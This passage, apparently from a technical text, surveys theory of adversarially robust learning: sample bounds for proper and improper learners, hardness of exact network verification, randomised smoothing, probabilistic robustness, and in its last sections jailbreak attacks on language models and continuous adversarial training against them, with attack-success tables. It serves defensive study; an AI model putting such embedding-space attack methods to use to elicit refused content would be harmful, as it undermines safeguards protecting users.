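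But k is an odd measure of an adversary's strength. If we store the same photograph with 16 bits per value instead of 8, each value has about 4,100 options within the same radius and log k rises to about 25,600, although the adversary can do hardly anything new. If the pixel values are real numbers, k is infinite and the bound is useless. Whether learning really requires more data as log k grows, or the log k term is only a by-product of the proofs, depends on what the learner is allowed to return.

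### A class that defeats every proper learner

A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the hypothesis class H, as RERM does. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several hypotheses. Without an adversary, the choice between proper and improper learners makes little difference to the data required, because empirical risk minimisation is proper and close to optimal. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that this choice can determine whether learning is possible when there is an adversary.

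A small version of their construction has three inputs on a line, at 10, 20 and 30, all with label 1, and ε = 1. The class has three hypotheses, each of which returns 1 everywhere except at one point:

| Hypothesis | Returns 0 only at | Input on which the adversary can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 10.5 | 10 |
| h₂ | 20.5 | 20 |
| h₃ | 30.5 | 30 |

Suppose D puts probability ½ on each of two of these inputs, and the learner receives one example, at 10. This example rules out h₁ but doesn't distinguish h₂ from h₃. If the other input in D is 20, h₃ has zero adversarial risk and h₂ has a risk of ½. If the other input is 30, the two risks are swapped. A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the class, so its average risk over the two cases is at least ¼.

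To show that m training examples are not enough, Montasser and colleagues use 3m inputs whose balls don't overlap. For every choice of m inputs, one hypothesis returns 0 at a single point in each of the m chosen balls. D is uniform over 2m of the inputs, so the hypothesis that fails only on the other m has zero adversarial risk. The learner trains on at most half of the inputs in D. Averaged over the possible distributions D, at least half of the m inputs on which its hypothesis fails belong to D, so its average risk is again at least (m/2) ÷ 2m = ¼.

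The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because no two hypotheses return 0 at the same point. A higher dimension would require the class to produce all four labellings of some pair of points. If some hypothesis returns 0 at both points, no other hypothesis returns 0 at either, so none gives them different labels. If no hypothesis returns 0 at both, the labelling with two 0s is missing.

The construction needs large balls, since each ball must contain a separate point for every hypothesis that fails there. For m = 10 that is about 10 million points, and the number grows roughly like 6.75^m. The number of training examples a proper learner needs can therefore grow at least in proportion to log k, where k is the number of points in each ball. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and a radius of 8/255, the balls contain enough points for a class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner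 fails with 4,500 training examples.

If the balls are infinite, the amount of training data a proper learner may need has no limit. Montasser and colleagues join the constructions for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one class. Each construction has its own inputs, and its hypotheses fail on all the others' inputs. The VC dimension stays at 1, but for any proper learner and every m, there is a distribution on which the learner fails. RERM does succeed on any one of these distributions once it has seen nearly all of the inputs. The class is artificial, and they leave open whether any class of neural networks used in practice behaves like this.

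For a given m, an improper learner can achieve zero adversarial risk on this class by taking a majority vote of any three hypotheses. At most one hypothesis returns 0 at any point, so the vote returns 1 everywhere. As in the earlier example with three corruptions, the vote lies outside H.

### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, even when the sets U(x) are infinite. In the realisable setting, their algorithm has four steps:

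1. Run RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is proportional to v.
2. Collect all the corruptions of all the training examples, and merge any two that have the same label and get the same answer from every hypothesis found in step 1. Since step 1 produces finitely many hypotheses, finitely many groups remain.
3. Reweight the groups repeatedly, much as Feige and colleagues reweighted single corruptions, to build a list of hypotheses of which at least 5/9 are right on every group.
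4. Shorten the list by random sampling, without losing the majority on any group.

The length of the final list depends on the dual VC dimension v*, which is the VC dimension we get when hypotheses and inputs exchange roles. A set of hypotheses is shattered if, for every way of splitting it into two groups, some input gets label 1 from all of one group and 0 from all of the other. The size of the largest shattered set is v*. For thresholds on a line, v* is 1, because an input that passes the higher of two thresholds must also pass the lower one. A random sample of hypotheses whose size is proportional to v* reproduces the vote shares of the full list to within 1/18 at every input at once, so a vote share of 5/9 in the full list remains at least ½ in the sample.

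Each of these hypotheses comes from about v examples, so about v·v* training examples are enough to rebuild the final vote. Yet the vote correctly classifies every corruption of all m training examples. A classifier that depends on so few examples is unlikely to be right on all the others by luck. This gives a sample bound proportional to v·v*/α, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of corruptions.

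However, v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. For v = 10, this means v* can reach 2,047 and v·v* can exceed 20,000. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, note that for linear classifiers and some neural networks, v* equals v or is at most polynomial in v. Either way, the computation is infeasible because Step 1 takes on the order of m^v runs of RERM, which is 10^40 for v = 10 and m = 10,000 examples.

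### Why a vote of RERMs works

In August 2026, Montasser removed v* from the sample bound with a much simpler method. It uses bagging, an old technique that trains one learner on many random resamples of the training set and takes a vote. Each round picks a number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on them. After a number of rounds proportional to v* + log(1/δ), the method returns the majority vote. In the realisable setting, the number of training examples it needs is proportional to

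(v + log(1/δ))/α

The amount of training data required is the same as without an adversary, up to a constant factor. The bound has no log k factor for a finite list of k corruptions, and it doesn't depend on the dimension of the space. Earlier bounds did depend on the dimension, even when they compared the learner's loss with the best achievable under a slightly larger ball of corruptions.

The proof relies on exchanging a maximum and an average. Let f_S be the hypothesis that RERM finds on a random training set S, and compare two adversaries:

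adversary who sees f_S: E over (x, y) and S of [ max over z in U(x) of the error of f_S at z ]

adversary who commits first: E over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of the probability over S that f_S(z) ≠ y ]

The value for an adversary who commits before seeing f_S always shrinks in proportion to v/m, up to a log factor, but for the class that defeats proper learners, the value for an adversary who sees f_S first can stay at ¼ or more however large m is.

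To see why, suppose a rule fixed before training picks one corruption z for each input x. The corrupted inputs and their labels then form an ordinary learning problem, and the VC dimension is still at most v. RERM makes no error on any corruption of its training examples, including those the rule picks, so the ordinary theory bounds its error on new examples corrupted by the rule. This is true of every fixed rule, including the one that picks the corruption most likely to fool f_S.

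In the class with 3m inputs, a given hypothesis with an adversarial risk of ¼ has probability (¾)^m of incurring no adversarial loss on m random examples. For m = 30, that is about 1 in 5,600. RERM can therefore keep failing only if it returns a different bad hypothesis nearly every time, and no two of these hypotheses fail at the same point. An adversary who sees f_S can choose the point where it fails, but one who must commit before seeing f_S has almost no chance of guessing that point.

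With a vote, even an adversary that knows everything has little advantage over one that must commit before training, because any z that makes the vote wrong would also have been a good choice before training. The adversarial risk of the vote is at most twice the value for the adversary who commits first.

That argument takes a vote over many independent training sets, but a real learner has only one, so Montasser uses resamples of it. A resample of m − 1 draws from m examples omits any particular example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%, so each training example can be used to test more than a third of the hypotheses. A recent result about the squares of the error probabilities removes the remaining log factor.

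### The proof by leaving out one example

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independently found proof that uses little more than counting. They disclose that its main ideas came from long exchanges with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the training set and returns 1 wherever at least half of the resulting hypotheses do.

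Suppose some hypothesis in H gets m examples right under every corruption. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out each example in turn, apply binomial bagging to the other m − 1, and prove that the adversary can fool the vote on at most 60v of the m left-out examples. This bound holds for every such sample and every perturbation map. When the examples are independent draws from D, each left-out example is equivalent to a new draw, so the expected adversarial risk with m − 1 training examples is at most 60v/m.

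The proof goes as follows:

1. For each of the q failures, fix one corruption zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote is wrong.
2. There are 2^(m−1) subsets without example i, and at least half of them produce a hypothesis that is wrong at zᵢ. That is at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. The average subset is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the fixed corruptions.
3. At least 1/16 of the subsets are wrong at q/5 or more of these corruptions. If fewer were, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5), which is exactly q/4.
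4. Write down each hypothesis's errors at the q corruptions as a pattern of zeros and ones. A class of VC dimension v produces at most (eq/v)^v patterns when q ≥ v. So at least 2^m/(16(eq/v)^v) subsets share a single pattern with q/5 or more errors.
5. If a subset contains example i, its hypothesis is right on all of U(xᵢ), and so at zᵢ. Every subset with the shared pattern must therefore omit every example on which the pattern has an error. At most 2^(m−q/5) subsets omit that many particular examples.

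Steps 4 and 5 are compatible only if

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)^v

The left side grows exponentially with q, while the right side grows like q^v. With v = 1 and q = 56, the left side is about 2,353 and the right side is about 2,436. At q = 57 the left side is larger. For any v, the inequality fails once q reaches 60v.

The calculation does not depend on the size of U(x). An adversary with 17^3,072 images to choose from must still use one of them to fool the vote, and step 1 needs only that image. The others matter only in step 5, where a larger set makes RERM harder to carry out, but the hypothesis it returns is still correct at zᵢ.

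Hanneke and Shaeiri get a guarantee with probability 1 − δ, instead of a bound on the average, by applying the method to the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1 and taking a majority of those votes. This gives a bound of a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/m. The constant in the proof is large. At v = 1, the bound on the expected risk falls to 1% only at about 6,000 examples.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

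Let R* be the lowest adversarial risk in H. In the agnostic setting, where R* may be positive, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

adversarial risk ≤ R* + C( √(R*(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m )

for some constant C. When R* is zero, this is the realisable bound again. In general, a number of examples proportional to (v + log(1/δ))/α² is enough, as in ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic result comes from an older reduction and has an extra factor of about (log m)². No method can improve on Hanneke and Shaeiri's rate for every perturbation map, because U(x) = {x} is one of the possible maps and the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply to it.

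The counting proof doesn't carry over directly, since RERM may now make errors on its training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare its errors on a random subset of the examples with its errors on the rest. On the subset, it makes no more adversarial errors than the best hypothesis for the full sample does. A bound on Rademacher complexity then limits how many more errors it makes on the rest.

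The method also has to change, because a majority vote can double the risk. An input's score is the share of hypotheses that return 1 on it. Suppose that for half of the inputs with label 0, the worst corruption has a score of 0.5, and for the other half, every corruption has a score of 0. The worst score then averages 0.25, but a majority vote that returns 1 at scores of 0.5 or more fails on half of these inputs. A threshold of 0.6 would fail on none of them.

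Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the score and use a third of the training examples, which they set aside, to choose the threshold. A good threshold always exists. If the worst score of an input with label 0 is 0.3, the thresholds up to 0.3 fail on it and the higher ones don't, so the loss on that input, averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1, is 0.3. Across all inputs, the best threshold does at least as well as the average. Finding it takes little data, because thresholds on a single score have a VC dimension of 1.

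### Classes and sets that need less

These bounds are for the worst perturbation map, and a particular map may need far fewer examples. A larger set of corruptions can also make learning easier. Suppose H contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so that v is infinite, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. Montasser and colleagues point out that the learner then only needs to consider the two constant classifiers. In the realisable setting, every example must have the same label, so one example is enough to learn it. Hanneke and Shaeiri list finding the optimal number of examples for a given class and map as an open problem.

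Some classes also have good proper learners. Hanneke and Shaeiri show this with the projection number, the smallest integer p ≥ 2 with the following property. For any finite collection of hypotheses from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/p of them dissent. Replacing the vote with this member gives a proper learner, and the leave-one-out argument still works with a fraction of 1/p in place of ½. In the realisable setting it needs a number of examples proportional to

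(pv log p + log(1/δ))/α

In the class with 3m inputs, p equals the number of hypotheses. If all of them vote, the majority returns 1 everywhere and only one hypothesis disagrees at any point, but no member of H returns 1 everywhere. For m = 10 there are about 30 million hypotheses, so the bound is not useful there.

### How often the learner has to run RERM

The sample bound no longer depends on v*, but the amount of computation still does. Exact binomial bagging needs 2^m runs of RERM. Random subsets can approximate the vote, and Montasser's method needs a total number of runs proportional to v* + log(1/δ). The runs don't depend on each other, so they can be done in parallel, unlike those of the 2019 reweighting method.

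Montasser also proved that the dependence on v* is unavoidable. For every v, there is a family of classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which v* − 1 runs are not enough, however many training examples the learner has. On some class in the family and some realisable distribution, the adversarial risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For v = 10, even 2,046 runs can fail. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three empirical risk minimisers is optimal up to a constant factor.

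The case v = 1, where v* = 3, shows the obstacle. Suppose the learner has run RERM twice and received f₁ and f₂. The adversary can use corruptions P and N, on which the hypotheses give these answers:

| Corruption | f₁ | f₂ | Any other hypothesis | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Any rule that combines only the outputs of f₁ and f₂ gives P and N the same label, so it mislabels one of them. With a third hypothesis, a majority vote labels both correctly.

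For larger v, each corruption with label 1 and each relevant corruption with label 0 fools at most B = 2^v − 1 hypotheses. If the learner has 2B hypotheses, the adversary can pick a corruption with label 1 that fools half of them and one with label 0 that fools the other half. Each hypothesis then gives the same answer at both corruptions. The adversary can't do this with 2B + 1 = v* hypotheses, because they can't be split into two groups of at most B.

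More data doesn't help, because Montasser makes the class so large that RERM almost never returns the perfect hypothesis. The inputs also come in so many blocks that a new input is almost always from a block the learner hasn't seen, where a random arrangement hides which corruption is P and which is N. The theorem applies to learners that access H only through RERM, so it doesn't rule out faster methods that exploit the structure of a particular class.

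The size k of the set of corruptions does not appear in the sample bound, but it does affect computation when a learner can call only an ordinary, non-robust learner. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro give a method whose number of calls grows with log k, and prove that such growth is unavoidable.

The theorems assume that each run of RERM finds the minimum, but with neural networks each run is a full round of adversarial training, which doesn't reliably find it.

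### Why the Gaussian model still needs more data

The 2026 bounds concern the hardest distribution for each class, so they do not contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who studied one easy family of distributions. In their Gaussian model, a low standard error takes one example and a low robust error takes about ε²√d examples.

Linear classifiers through the origin have v = d. For the hardest distribution, ordinary learning in the realisable setting therefore already takes a number of examples proportional to d/α. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the comparison looks like this:

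| | Gaussian model | Hardest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1 | d/α |
| ℓ∞ adversary | ε²√d | d/α |

With d = 10,000 and α = 1%, d/α is a million, while √d is 100. The adversary can make the Gaussian problem many times harder, but it can still be far easier than the worst case.

Voting wouldn't remove the gap in the Gaussian model, because Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also covers improper learners. In that model, a few noisy examples don't determine θ precisely enough. In the class where proper learners fail, by contrast, the data are sufficient, and the learners fail because they must choose a predictor from H.

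Photographs also follow a particular distribution, and networks learn to classify them from far fewer examples than the worst-case bounds require. The networks that do best on CIFAR-10 have many more weights than the 50,000 training images, and the VC dimension of a large network can be higher still. A bound proportional to v/m then exceeds 1 and puts no limit on the error, with or without an adversary. The 2026 results show that the number of corruptions alone does not raise the worst-case data requirement, but they do not rule out Schmidt and colleagues' explanation of why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was so low. Montasser and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that learning under a specific distribution is harder to characterise, because empirical risk minimisation is not always the best method there, even without an adversary.

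## How can the worst case over a huge set be computed or approximated?

The amount of training data needed doesn't have to grow with the number of corruptions, but RERM still has to find the largest loss over U(x) for each training example. No computer can do this for 17^3,072 images by checking them one at a time. Projected gradient descent searches the set but can miss the worst image, so it gives only a lower bound on the largest loss.

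### Why an exact answer is hard

A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear. Once we fix which hidden units have positive inputs, the network's score is a linear function of x, and linear programming can find its highest value on the part of the ball where that pattern holds. A network without rectified units needs only one linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. A network with 100 rectified units may have as many as 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30.

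To see why no shortcut is likely, we can build a logic puzzle into a network. Let each input range from 0 to 1, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, and let the score be a sum of penalties:

- For each input a, add the smaller of a and 1 − a, which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. Two rectified units compute it, as max(0, a) − 2 max(0, a − 0.5).
- For each condition such as "a or b or not c", add max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is zero if the condition holds and 1 if it fails.

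If some assignment of zeros and ones meets every condition, the score reaches zero somewhere in the ball; otherwise it is at least 1 everywhere. An algorithm that always finds the exact minimum could therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

Exact verification remains hard even when the network is restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for any set of inputs that contains a small ball. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is still hard for a deep network with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights.

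*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

All these results concern the hardest networks, so a particular trained network may be easier to verify. For large ones, though, researchers usually change the problem:

| Method | What it does to the maximum over U(x) | What it says about the true maximum |
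|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | enlarges the set of reachable outputs | upper bound |
| Randomised smoothing | keeps the maximum but changes the classifier | bound for the new classifier only |
| Sampling | takes the maximum over random draws | lower bound |
| Average | takes the mean over random corruptions | lower bound |
| Quantile | ignores a small fraction of corruptions | lower bound |
| Continuous embeddings | searches a ball of vectors instead of a set of texts | no bound in general |

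### Enclosing the outputs in a larger set

A relaxation replaces the set of scores the adversary can reach with a larger set that is easier to compute. If every score in the larger set gives the right label, no attack inside U(x) can succeed, and the classifier is certified robust on that example.

The simplest relaxation tracks an interval for each unit. The tiny network from earlier has the score max(0, x) + 3 max(0, −x) − 1. Its input is 0.1 and the label is −1, so the network is right wherever the score is negative. If ε is 0.4, x can lie anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5.

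1. The first unit, max(0, x), lies between 0 and 0.5.
2. The second unit, max(0, −x), lies between 0 and 0.3, so three times its value lies between 0 and 0.9.
3. The score therefore lies between −1 and 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4.

The true maximum is −0.1, at x = −0.3, so the network is robust here, but the interval bound can't prove it. The bound adds the first unit's value at x = 0.5 to the second unit's value at x = −0.3, although x can't have both values at once.

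| ε | True highest score | Interval bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | robust, and the bound proves it |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 | robust, but the bound can't prove it |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | an attack exists |

Splitting the interval at zero fixes the problem at ε = 0.4. Only one unit is active on each side, and the bounds become −0.1 on the left and −0.5 on the right. Branch-and-bound verifiers use this idea, but splitting on every unit of a large network again produces 2^n cases.

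Another remedy is to bound each unit by a line. Between −0.3 and 0.5, max(0, x) never exceeds 0.625x + 0.1875, the line joining its endpoints, and max(0, −x) never exceeds −0.375x + 0.1875. Substituting these lines into the score gives −0.5x − 0.25, whose maximum on the interval is −0.1. The bound is exact for this network, but in deeper networks the gaps between the lines and the units tend to accumulate.

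A learner can also minimise such an upper bound during training, instead of the loss that an attack finds. This makes the trained network easier to certify but usually less accurate, because the weights have to keep the bound low as well as fit the data. The share of test examples with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Smoothing the classifier with noise

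Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's insides. It replaces the classifier f with a new one, g, which returns the label that f gives most often when we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for g in 2019. If f returns the winning label with probability p above one half under the noise, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

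σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the normal distribution function.

The proof bounds how much probability the winning region can lose when the adversary moves the centre of the noise by a distance r. Among all regions with probability p, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. Its probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half until r reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). If f is linear, its decision boundary is flat and σΦ⁻¹(p) is the exact distance to it.

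With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. But p is unknown, so we have to estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of the input. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. This limits the radius to 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 4.3σ.

The method suits ℓ2 balls much better than ℓ∞ balls. The usual ℓ∞ ball on CIFAR-10 has a radius of 8/255, and the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it has a radius of (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, we can certify a radius of at most 0.95. Doubling σ would let us certify 1.74 if p were at least 0.9998, but f would then have to classify images through noise with a standard deviation of half the range from black to white.

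### Checking a random sample

Sampling replaces the maximum over U(x) with the maximum over n random draws from it. If a fraction q of the corruptions is harmful, the probability that all n draws miss them is (1 − q)^n. When one corruption in a million is harmful, we need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of finding one. If none of those draws is harmful, we can be 95% confident that at most about one corruption in a million is, but we still don't know how large the loss is on the worst one.

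Harmful corruptions can be far rarer than that and still be easy for an adversary to find. For the earlier linear classifier with 784 small weights, the worst change of 0.1 per pixel lowered the margin by 0.784, while random changes of the same size typically shifted it by about 0.028. If the margin is 0.2, one gradient step finds a successful attack, but a random change succeeds less than once in a trillion draws.

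### A guarantee from a few corruptions per example

The scenario approach, which Marco Campi and co-workers developed for control and optimisation under uncertainty, allows a stronger conclusion from finitely many cases. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to adversarial risk. Its main example is support vector regression, which predicts a number by drawing a band around a line or curve. The prediction fails if the adversary can move an example outside the band.

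Training uses only M corruptions of each example, so the problem has finitely many constraints and ordinary software can solve it. To bound the risk over the full set, Campi and colleagues then count the training examples that meet at least one of these conditions:

- some point in the example's full adversarial set lies outside the band;
- one of its M corruptions lies exactly on the band's edge.

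Examples on the edge matter because they determine where the band goes. An example that meets neither condition could be removed without changing the band, so it is almost like a new test case. If s of the N training examples meet at least one condition, the adversarial risk is close to s/N. The exact bounds hold with probability at least 1 − β, for a β the user chooses. They require no knowledge of the data distribution, except that the outputs for a given input have a density.

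With 500 artificial examples and β = 0.0001, the results were:

| Corruptions used in training | Half-width of the band | Count s | Bounds on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| 5 points within each adversarial set | 0.426 | 7 | 0% to 5.5% |
| 5 points, some beyond the set | 0.460 | 4 | at most 4.4% |

Campi and colleagues also used flight data from a NASA model aircraft in a stall. Training with 15 corruptions per example made the band 18% wider and lowered the upper bound on adversarial risk from 12% to 2.9%.

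The difficulty has moved from training to computing the count s, which requires checking whether the whole adversarial set of each training example fits inside the band. For a linear band and a ball, this check is a convex problem. For more complicated curves it may not be, and Campi and colleagues suggest checking a grid of points when exact methods fail, which is only approximate. The general theory also requires the training problem to be convex in the parameters. This excludes ordinary neural networks, for which the check would in any case be the NP-hard problem of exact verification.

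### Averages instead of maxima

If nature rather than an opponent corrupts the inputs, the maximum may be the wrong target. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* replaces it with an average over a chosen noise distribution:

E[ average of loss(f(x′), y) over random x′ near x ]

To minimise this, the learner adds fresh noise to every training input and otherwise trains as usual. One noisy copy of each input at a time is enough because the errors cancel across a large dataset, so the method takes no more computation than ordinary training.

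The paper's example in favour of averages is medical scanners that add random noise. A network that withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under ordinary noise on the rest could misdiagnose many patients. A network that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall would be safer, even if an adversary could fool it more often.

The average also generalises better from training data than the worst case does. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on noise correctly classified 98.1% of noisy training images and 92.4% of noisy test images. A PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 67.3% on training images to 40.1% on test images. But the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was only 0.2%.

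### Quantiles and probabilistic robustness

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise between the average and the maximum loss. They choose a distribution over the corruptions in U(x) and a tolerance ρ, such as 1%. A classifier is probabilistically robust on an example if it mislabels at most a fraction ρ of the corruptions. For a general loss, they replace the maximum with a quantile, the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ.

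Suppose the loss is 0.1 on 98% of the corruptions, 2 on another 1.5% and 10 on the last 0.5%. With ρ = 1%, the possible summaries are:

| Summary of the losses | Value |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.18 |
| Quantile | 2 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 6 |
| Maximum | 10 |

Quantiles are awkward to minimise, so Robey and colleagues train on the average of the worst fraction ρ, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. It is never below the quantile, and it equals

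min over t of { t + E[max(0, loss − t)]/ρ }

In the example, t = 2 gives 2 + (0.005 × 8)/0.01 = 6. The search over t is convex for any network, and random draws are enough to estimate the expectation.

In high dimensions, ignoring even a tiny fraction ρ of the corruptions greatly weakens the adversary. Robey and colleagues analyse linear classifiers for two normal classes, with perturbations drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Only the part of the perturbation at right angles to the boundary matters, and in d dimensions its typical size is about ε/√d. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, probabilistic robustness is equivalent to robustness against a worst-case adversary with radius 0.042ε. If ρ is one in a million, the equivalent radius is only 0.086ε. This explains their theorem that, for any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness vanishes as d grows. It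 also means that probabilistic robustness offers little protection against an adversary who can choose the direction of the perturbation.

Robey and colleagues also prove that probabilistic robustness can need less data. For every ρ₀ between 0 and ½, they construct a hypothesis class with this sample complexity:

| Tolerance ρ | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀) |
| from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ | a constant, as in ordinary learning |

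Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that for every ρ below 1, some class of VC dimension at most 1 has no successful proper learner under the probabilistic loss. The class is specially built for each ρ, and other classes behave differently. In the construction, each ball contains a region with exactly a fraction ρ of the volume, where every hypothesis is wrong. These errors use up the whole tolerance, so any further error region, however small, changes the loss from 0 to 1. The earlier argument against proper learners then applies almost unchanged.

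The sharp cutoff at ρ causes the difficulty. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss instead rises gradually with the fraction of harmful corruptions, minimising the average loss on the training set succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension.

### The rare case is the one an adversary looks for

Raman and colleagues describe the opponent in these definitions as a "lazy adversary", who picks a corruption at random instead of searching for a bad one. A tolerance of 1% in a ball of 10^3,780 images allows 10^3,778 harmful ones, and a real attacker needs only one. The CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues show the difference:

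| Training | No noise | Right on at least 99% of random corruptions | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Worst fraction ρ | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models and concluded that adversarial training generally also provides robustness to random noise. They object to counting images that the classifier gets wrong without noise. Among the images their networks classified correctly, 98.0% passed the 99% test after PGD training, compared with 94.9% after training on uniform noise. Under AutoAttack, the PGD-trained network scored 46.3% and the noise-trained network scored 0%.

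Their ranking depends on leaving out those initial errors. Across all test images, about 89% are both correctly classified and robust to 99% of the noise after noise training, compared with 82% after PGD training. Noise training is therefore still the better choice for someone who expects only random noise, but it gives no reliable protection against an attack.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) move adversarial training from the worst case towards the average case. They generate adversarial examples and give those with higher loss less weight, in proportion to e^(−c × loss) for a constant c. With c = 1, an example with a loss of 1 gets over seven times the weight of one with a loss of 3. They report that this consistently improves probabilistic robustness, but it does so by giving less weight to the cases that determine adversarial risk.

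### Word substitutions

Text has no small continuous changes, so U(x) often contains the sentences made by replacing words with listed substitutes. If each of 20 words has 10 substitutes, each position has 11 options, including the original word, which gives 11^20 sentences, about 6.7 × 10^20. Checking them at a million per second would take 21 million years.

If the classifier adds up a score for each word, the adversary can find the worst sentence by choosing the worst option in each position separately, which takes 220 look-ups. This method fails for a neural network, where the effect of one word depends on the others.

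Intervals can still give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A language network represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. For each position in the sentence, we can draw the smallest box around the 11 possible embeddings and propagate the boxes through the network, as Robin Jia and co-workers did in 2019. The amount of computation grows with the number of words in the sentence rather than the number of possible sentences.

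The boxes also contain points that aren't the embedding of any word. Suppose a position has two possible words, with embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the score is the sum of the coordinates minus 1.5. Both words score −0.5, but the corner of the box at (1, 1) scores 0.5. The bound therefore allows for an attack that no choice of words can produce.

### Prompts for language models

The set of prompts an attacker might give a language model is larger still. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible sequences of 20 tokens. The attacker looks for a "jailbreak", a prompt that makes the model produce harmful content it was trained to refuse. Searching for such prompts at every training step is slow because tokens can't be changed gradually.

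In continuous adversarial training, the adversary searches among embeddings instead. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes the method. Given a harmful request, the adversary may move each token's embedding by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, and looks for the changes that make a harmful response most likely. Gradient steps can do this quickly because embeddings are vectors of real numbers. The learner then adjusts the model to make a safe response more likely than the harmful one at the altered embeddings, while also training on ordinary questions to keep the model useful.

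Most points in the embedding ball correspond to no text, and the ball leaves out prompts that add tokens or reword the request. It is therefore not a relaxation of the set of prompts, and a low loss throughout the ball doesn't guarantee safety against real prompts. Support for the method comes from experiments and simplified models.

Fu and Wang offer a partial explanation for why it works. They study a simplified transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its input, and prove an upper bound on its error when an adversary perturbs some of those examples directly. The first term of the bound shrinks as the embedding radius used in training grows, but a constant term remains, and a falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls.

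The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty that keeps these values close together. They tested the method with and without the penalty on six models, against six kinds of jailbreak. The attack rates in the table are averages over the six kinds. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed reference model.

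| Model | Attack success: original, continuous, with penalty | Usefulness: original, continuous, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60%, 8%, 11% | 77%, 37%, 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 60%, 5%, 6% | 91%, 16%, 29% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21%, 12%, 6% | 87%, 68%, 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20%, 2%, 3% | 86%, 46%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54%, 13%, 9% | 91%, 77%, 74% |
| Gemma-2B | 22%, 6%, 6% | 64%, 42%, 40% |

Continuous training made every model much harder to attack, and took less than 17 minutes per model. It also made every model less useful, and Mistral drastically so. Fu and Wang conclude that their penalty improves the trade-off. The improvement is clearest for Vicuna, which regained most of its usefulness, and for Llama-2, where attacks succeeded half as often. But on Llama-3.1, the penalty made both averages worse.

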